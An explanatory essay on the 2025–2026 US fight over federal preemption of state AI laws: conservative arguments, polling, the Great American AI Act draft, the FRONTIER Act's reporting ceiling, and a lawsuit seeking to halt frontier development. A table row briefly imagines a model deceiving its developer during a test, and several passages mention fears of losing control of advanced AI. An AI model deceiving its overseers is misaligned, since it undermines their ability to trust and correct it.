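Steinhauser made his fullest argument to conservatives in comments to The Verge in the days before Trump signed the order. He began with federalism and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers not given to the federal government to the states or the people. He said many conservatives and libertarians had supported the principle "at least in theory", and defended it more firmly when Washington tried to overturn their own work. He cited Republican resistance to the Obama administration on healthcare as a precedent.

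That is a candid account of how politicians behave, but it also shows why the appeal is weak. A Republican who invokes federalism when a Democrat is president may lose interest in it under Trump. In the order, Trump also made a constitutional argument, accusing some states of regulating beyond their borders. A state rule for a model sold nationwide can easily have that effect. Steinhauser's case is stronger for laws about what a chatbot may do to a child in Texas than for rules on how a California company trains its models.

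He also found the most agreement on harm to children. He described conservative lawmakers' fears about families, young people's mental health and suicides linked to AI. His colleague Peyton Hornberger told Woolf that concern about AI fell into "two big buckets", immediate harms and long-term existential threats, and that the current wave of state policy dealt with the first.

Steinhauser's religious argument mostly concerns the long-term threats. He said faith leaders and ordinary Texans kept telling him that AI seemed like something that would "attempt to replace God". He had earlier told Woolf that the main issue on the right was "man's place in the cosmos", the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. He added a secular fear that people "could easily lose control" of advanced AI while its developers neglected safety. Both are stronger reasons to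 object to building superhuman AI than to defend the Texas law, which mainly restricts harmful uses and would not stop a company from building such a system. They may still have helped Steinhauser politically, since a voter who distrusts AI altogether is unlikely to want fewer rules for it.

His last argument was that if the economy turned bad and companies were replacing workers with AI, voters would blame Republicans for having given technology companies so much freedom. Republicans were "going to own" such an economy, he said, though he did not think a downturn was inevitable. In his view, they were responding to the industry's money instead of looking six to nine months ahead. He estimated that the industry was on course to spend $250 million to $300 million on lobbying, political committees and advocacy groups.

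Steinhauser was more generous about Cruz than about the party. As evidence of the senator's sincerity, he recalled that Cruz had campaigned against ethanol subsidies in Iowa and still won the state. Steinhauser had asked Cruz whether the United States and China could agree to compete commercially without racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but Cruz did not believe such a deal was possible. If Cruz is right, American restraint would only hand the lead to China. Steinhauser thinks advanced AI is different from other industries because of the danger of losing control of it.

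At the signing, Cruz stood beside Trump and made the same case in public, saying that AI was a race and that "whoever wins, the values of that country will affect all of AI". He contrasted Chinese surveillance and central control with American free speech and individual liberty. Steinhauser told the Tribune after the signing that the Texas law was a necessary way to "pump the brakes" and that without safeguards "big tech just sort of runs the country".

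### The polls behind the warning

Steinhauser admitted to The Verge that polling was at an early stage. The article cited two surveys by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and the polling company YouGov. Scholars at the institute had already criticised the moratorium.

In June the Institute for Family Studies asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55 per cent opposed it and 18 per cent supported it. The November survey, published in the institute's *Poll*, asked about adding such a block to "a military spending bill", which 57 per cent opposed and 19 per cent supported. Among Trump voters, 43 per cent were opposed, 25 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent were unsure. The institute's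 summary claims "majorities across parties", but the opposition among Trump voters, the most relevant figure for a warning to Republicans, was a plurality.

The wording probably helped the opponents. "Block states" describes a loss without mentioning any benefit, and the November question also invited objections to putting AI policy in a military bill. YouGov asked 14,928 adults a plainer question on 26 November, in *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025). No answer on its five-way scale drew more than 30 per cent, so opposition in that poll could not have been above half.

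The industry's poll had the opposite result. Morning Consult surveyed 1,978 registered voters between 22 and 24 November for TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Asked to choose between "a single national development policy" and 50 states "mandating their own", 71 per cent chose the national policy. The question had no option for unsure respondents. They then considered a series of statements, mostly about the dangers of fragmented state rules or losing to China, and when they were asked again the figure rose to 75 per cent.

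These results are compatible, since a voter may want one good national policy and still object to Congress blocking state laws before it has written one. In the TechNet poll, 70 per cent agreed that national standards could still let states address their own residents' concerns. Neither the choice TechNet offered nor the institute's two questions covered a federal law that replaced state protections with comparable ones.

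Those questions also don't show how many people would change their vote over AI, and Steinhauser's warning to Republicans depends on that. The institute asked about this in a later survey, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, and most Americans said they would be willing to vote against candidates over their position on AI. But this is easy to tell a pollster, and on election day voters have to weigh AI against everything else they care about.

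## The federal bills of 2026 and the case for a national minimum

In his executive order, Trump had told White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, a set of nonbinding recommendations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalising a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. States could still enforce general child-protection laws, including those against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

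The exception for children did not win over social conservatives. Within days the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups launched the Alliance for a Better Future to campaign for tougher AI rules. It planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. It is separate from Steinhauser's similarly named organisation.

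### What the June draft would have displaced

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* (Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) called the draft the Republicans' "last realistic chance" to write federal AI rules before the midterm elections. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft combined preemption with substantial federal rules.

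The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, such as requirements that companies test models before release (Insurance Journal, 2026). States could still have regulated how people and businesses used AI. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office said it would also "federalize" the laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones, in California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois law would survive, which seems to conflict with the office's list.

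The draft could have reached much further than that list. Charlie Bullock, one of the two LawAI lawyers who had analysed the 2025 compromise, expected courts to judge a state law by what it did in practice, so a state could not save a rule on training by presenting it as a rule on use. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) concluded that the draft would almost certainly preempt the Texas law, because that law forbids developing AI for certain purposes. The draft's effect on child-safety laws for chatbots was less certain. Many regulate the company operating the chatbot, but that company may be able to comply only by changing how the model is trained.

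In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Federally licensed auditors would have checked compliance twice a year, and violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Companies would have had 15 days to report a serious safety incident and 24 hours to report an imminent risk.

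### The Alliance's answer

The Alliance asked Congress for a national minimum that states could exceed. Steinhauser praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He also supported the independent audits, which the industry group NetChoice called "aggressive", but he objected to preemption. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said in a statement that Roll Call published. He believed states had already done far more for child safety and consumer protection, and he told the Washington Examiner that they "should continue to lead".

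The demands in these statements differ. A federal law could match the protections of the state laws it preempted and still forbid states to go further. Bullock would have accepted such a law if it preempted only state laws on catastrophic risk. A national minimum is a stronger demand because stricter state laws would survive however good the federal law was.

Steinhauser's complaint about child safety also depends on how courts would have read the draft. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, a Republican who supported the draft, said it preserved states' and parents' ability to protect children. That is true of laws governing how companies offer chatbots to minors, but doubtful for laws that would require a company to retrain the model.

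### One reporting duty under a floor and a ceiling

In July Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier-model rules into a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, and narrowed the preemption. Section 9 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Texas law's bans on building AI for harmful purposes are outside those areas, and the bill expressly exempts state laws protecting minors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so the word "new" apparently does not protect existing state duties.

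The reporting rule shows the difference between a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a developer learns that someone has stolen the weights of its newest model, the numbers that determine how the model works. Under the July bill, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A state might want the same report within 24 hours, or reports about other events as well.

| What a state might require | With the federal rule as a floor | With the July bill as a ceiling |
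|---|---|---|
| A report to the state within 24 hours | Allowed; the developer must meet both deadlines | Barred |
| A report when a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, which the federal definition leaves out | Allowed | Barred |
| Incident reports from developers whose models are too small for the federal rule | Allowed | Apparently barred, though no federal duty applies |
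| A report from a hospital when an AI tool it uses harms a patient | Allowed | Allowed, because the hospital uses the model and did not develop it |

The third row comes from a mismatch in the bill. The federal reporting duty applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, but section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model from state reporting duties. A court might confine section 9 to frontier models because its headings use that term, but the definition of a developer does not. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, raised a similar worry in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, warning that courts might apply the clause to laws about AI's safety for patients and consumers.

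Under the ceiling, states could still help enforce the 72-hour rule, but they could not shorten it. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day, though the state's case would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

Carson also objected that preemption would begin at once and never expire, while the audits would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines partly support this. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors, and the largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor one year after the department issued the first licence. If it issued that licence on the day the rules were due, the requirement would take effect after about 18 months. A simpler yearly audit would begin after one year, but states would lose their own audit powers immediately.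 Under a national minimum, state laws would remain in force in the meantime.

### The case for a single standard

Supporters of a single national standard have a good argument about development in particular, because a state that regulates how a company trains a model also affects the version people in other states use. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Houchin said that fifty different laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China and do little for consumers.

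The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that it expects from faster AI adoption. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence for the size of the benefit. CCIA also found that state legislators proposed 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Complying with 131 laws is a real burden, but a much smaller one than the number of bills suggests.

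Bullock, who opposed the June draft as written, seems to make the best case for federal rules. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. The companies pay their own auditors, who may therefore compete to be the least troublesome. The Commerce Department could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licences of those who did poor work. Bullock also points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, can comply with California's law by publishing a cursory account of its safety practices, because the state has no realistic way to demand more. Without a statute, the federal government improvises, as it did on 12 June, when the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

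This argument supports federal regulation, but federal regulation does not require a limit on how strict state laws can be. The Commerce Department could license auditors while Illinois kept its own law. A national minimum would also protect people in states that had passed no AI laws.

A national minimum would not remove the patchwork. Where state rules differ only in strictness, as with 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere, and sending a report two days earlier would probably cost little. But then the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, which is what the White House objects to. Other rules can conflict without either being stricter. If one state wanted an audit published in full and another wanted parts of it kept secret, a national minimum would not resolve the conflict. Even deciding which laws are "more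 protective" could be difficult, for instance if a state demanded faster reports about fewer kinds of incident.

Congress could deal with such conflicts one at a time, which is close to the narrow preemption Bullock prefers. For incident reporting, the floor looks better than the July bill's ceiling, because the extra burden is small and nobody yet knows which incidents will matter most. The case for uniform federal rules is stronger for audits, where duplicate inspections would cost more and states have less expertise. Bullock worried mainly that broad preemption would block the state laws of 2027 to 2029, when models will be more capable. Congress passes AI laws so rarely that a ceiling written for the models of 2026 could stay in place long after it was out of date.

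### Florida and Massachusetts

In early June the Alliance also praised AI safety proposals in Florida, where Republicans under Governor Ron DeSantis were pressing for tougher rules. Its policy director, Riki Parikh, has argued for stronger state guardrails. Supporting Florida's proposals helped the Alliance's case with Republicans, who could less easily dismiss state regulation as a Californian project when DeSantis wanted it too. Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" that same month.

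ARI put pressure on one member of Congress, Representative Trahan. In the week the draft appeared, it ran two advertisements in her Massachusetts district, "Amazing Grace" and "Protect Our Rights". They asked her constituents to call her and sign a petition, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. ARI had started the petition in May with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode, Design It for Us and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible, and it had more than 4,000 signatures. More than forty organisations had also written to Trahan the week before.

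The Alliance relied more than ARI on Steinhauser's comments to reporters. In its 2025 advertisements, it had warned Washington viewers about AI in general, whereas ARI named the legislator, the issue and the action it wanted. ARI's method was better suited to changing one vote, and Trahan was the right target because Obernolte needed a Democratic partner. The Alliance had less to offer in a Democratic district, but Steinhauser could speak to Republicans who might ignore Carson, a former Democratic congressman.

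The Alliance may have been preparing to lobby more directly. The Washington Examiner described Steinhauser as chief executive of the "Alliance for Secure AI Action". Charities often use "Action" in the name of a sister organisation that can lobby without a charity's limits, though the article does not explain the name.

### The November lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits, reportedly including the Alliance, sued leading AI companies in San Francisco County Superior Court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) names Public Citizen as another plaintiff and lists the defendants as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

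The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Under this law, a court can order a company to stop such a practice but cannot award damages. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this test if it spent its own resources responding to a threat to its mission. The nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge that building advanced AI is an unfair business practice, which is much harder than challenging a false advertisement.

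The legal minimum that the Alliance wanted in June 2026 went well beyond its earlier demands. In July 2025 it had endorsed voluntary company standards with federal oversight. Companies could have kept building more powerful models under either approach.

The suit is also hard to reconcile with Steinhauser's defence of states as laboratories. A Texas law leaves other states free to try something else, but an order from a San Francisco judge halting frontier development would affect the whole country. Supporters of preemption could cite such an order as proof that AI development needs a national rule. Neither of the two House texts would clearly have prevented the suit, since both exempt generally applicable state laws. But the companies could argue that a court order to stop training models regulates development, whatever law it is based on.

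### Preemption in December 2026

By early December Congress had passed no law preempting state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee when its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was not yet public. The summary describes the form of law the Alliance had requested in June, but the bill's wording will determine how much states can do.

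The Senate was considering something closer to a national maximum than a minimum. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reported that in September Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risk, and a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

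Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control the House. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that preemption would need support from both parties, and the election has made that support harder to do without. For now, the executive order lets the Justice Department challenge state AI laws in court, but states can keep passing them. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 after Governor Ned Lamont rejected CCIA's request for a veto.
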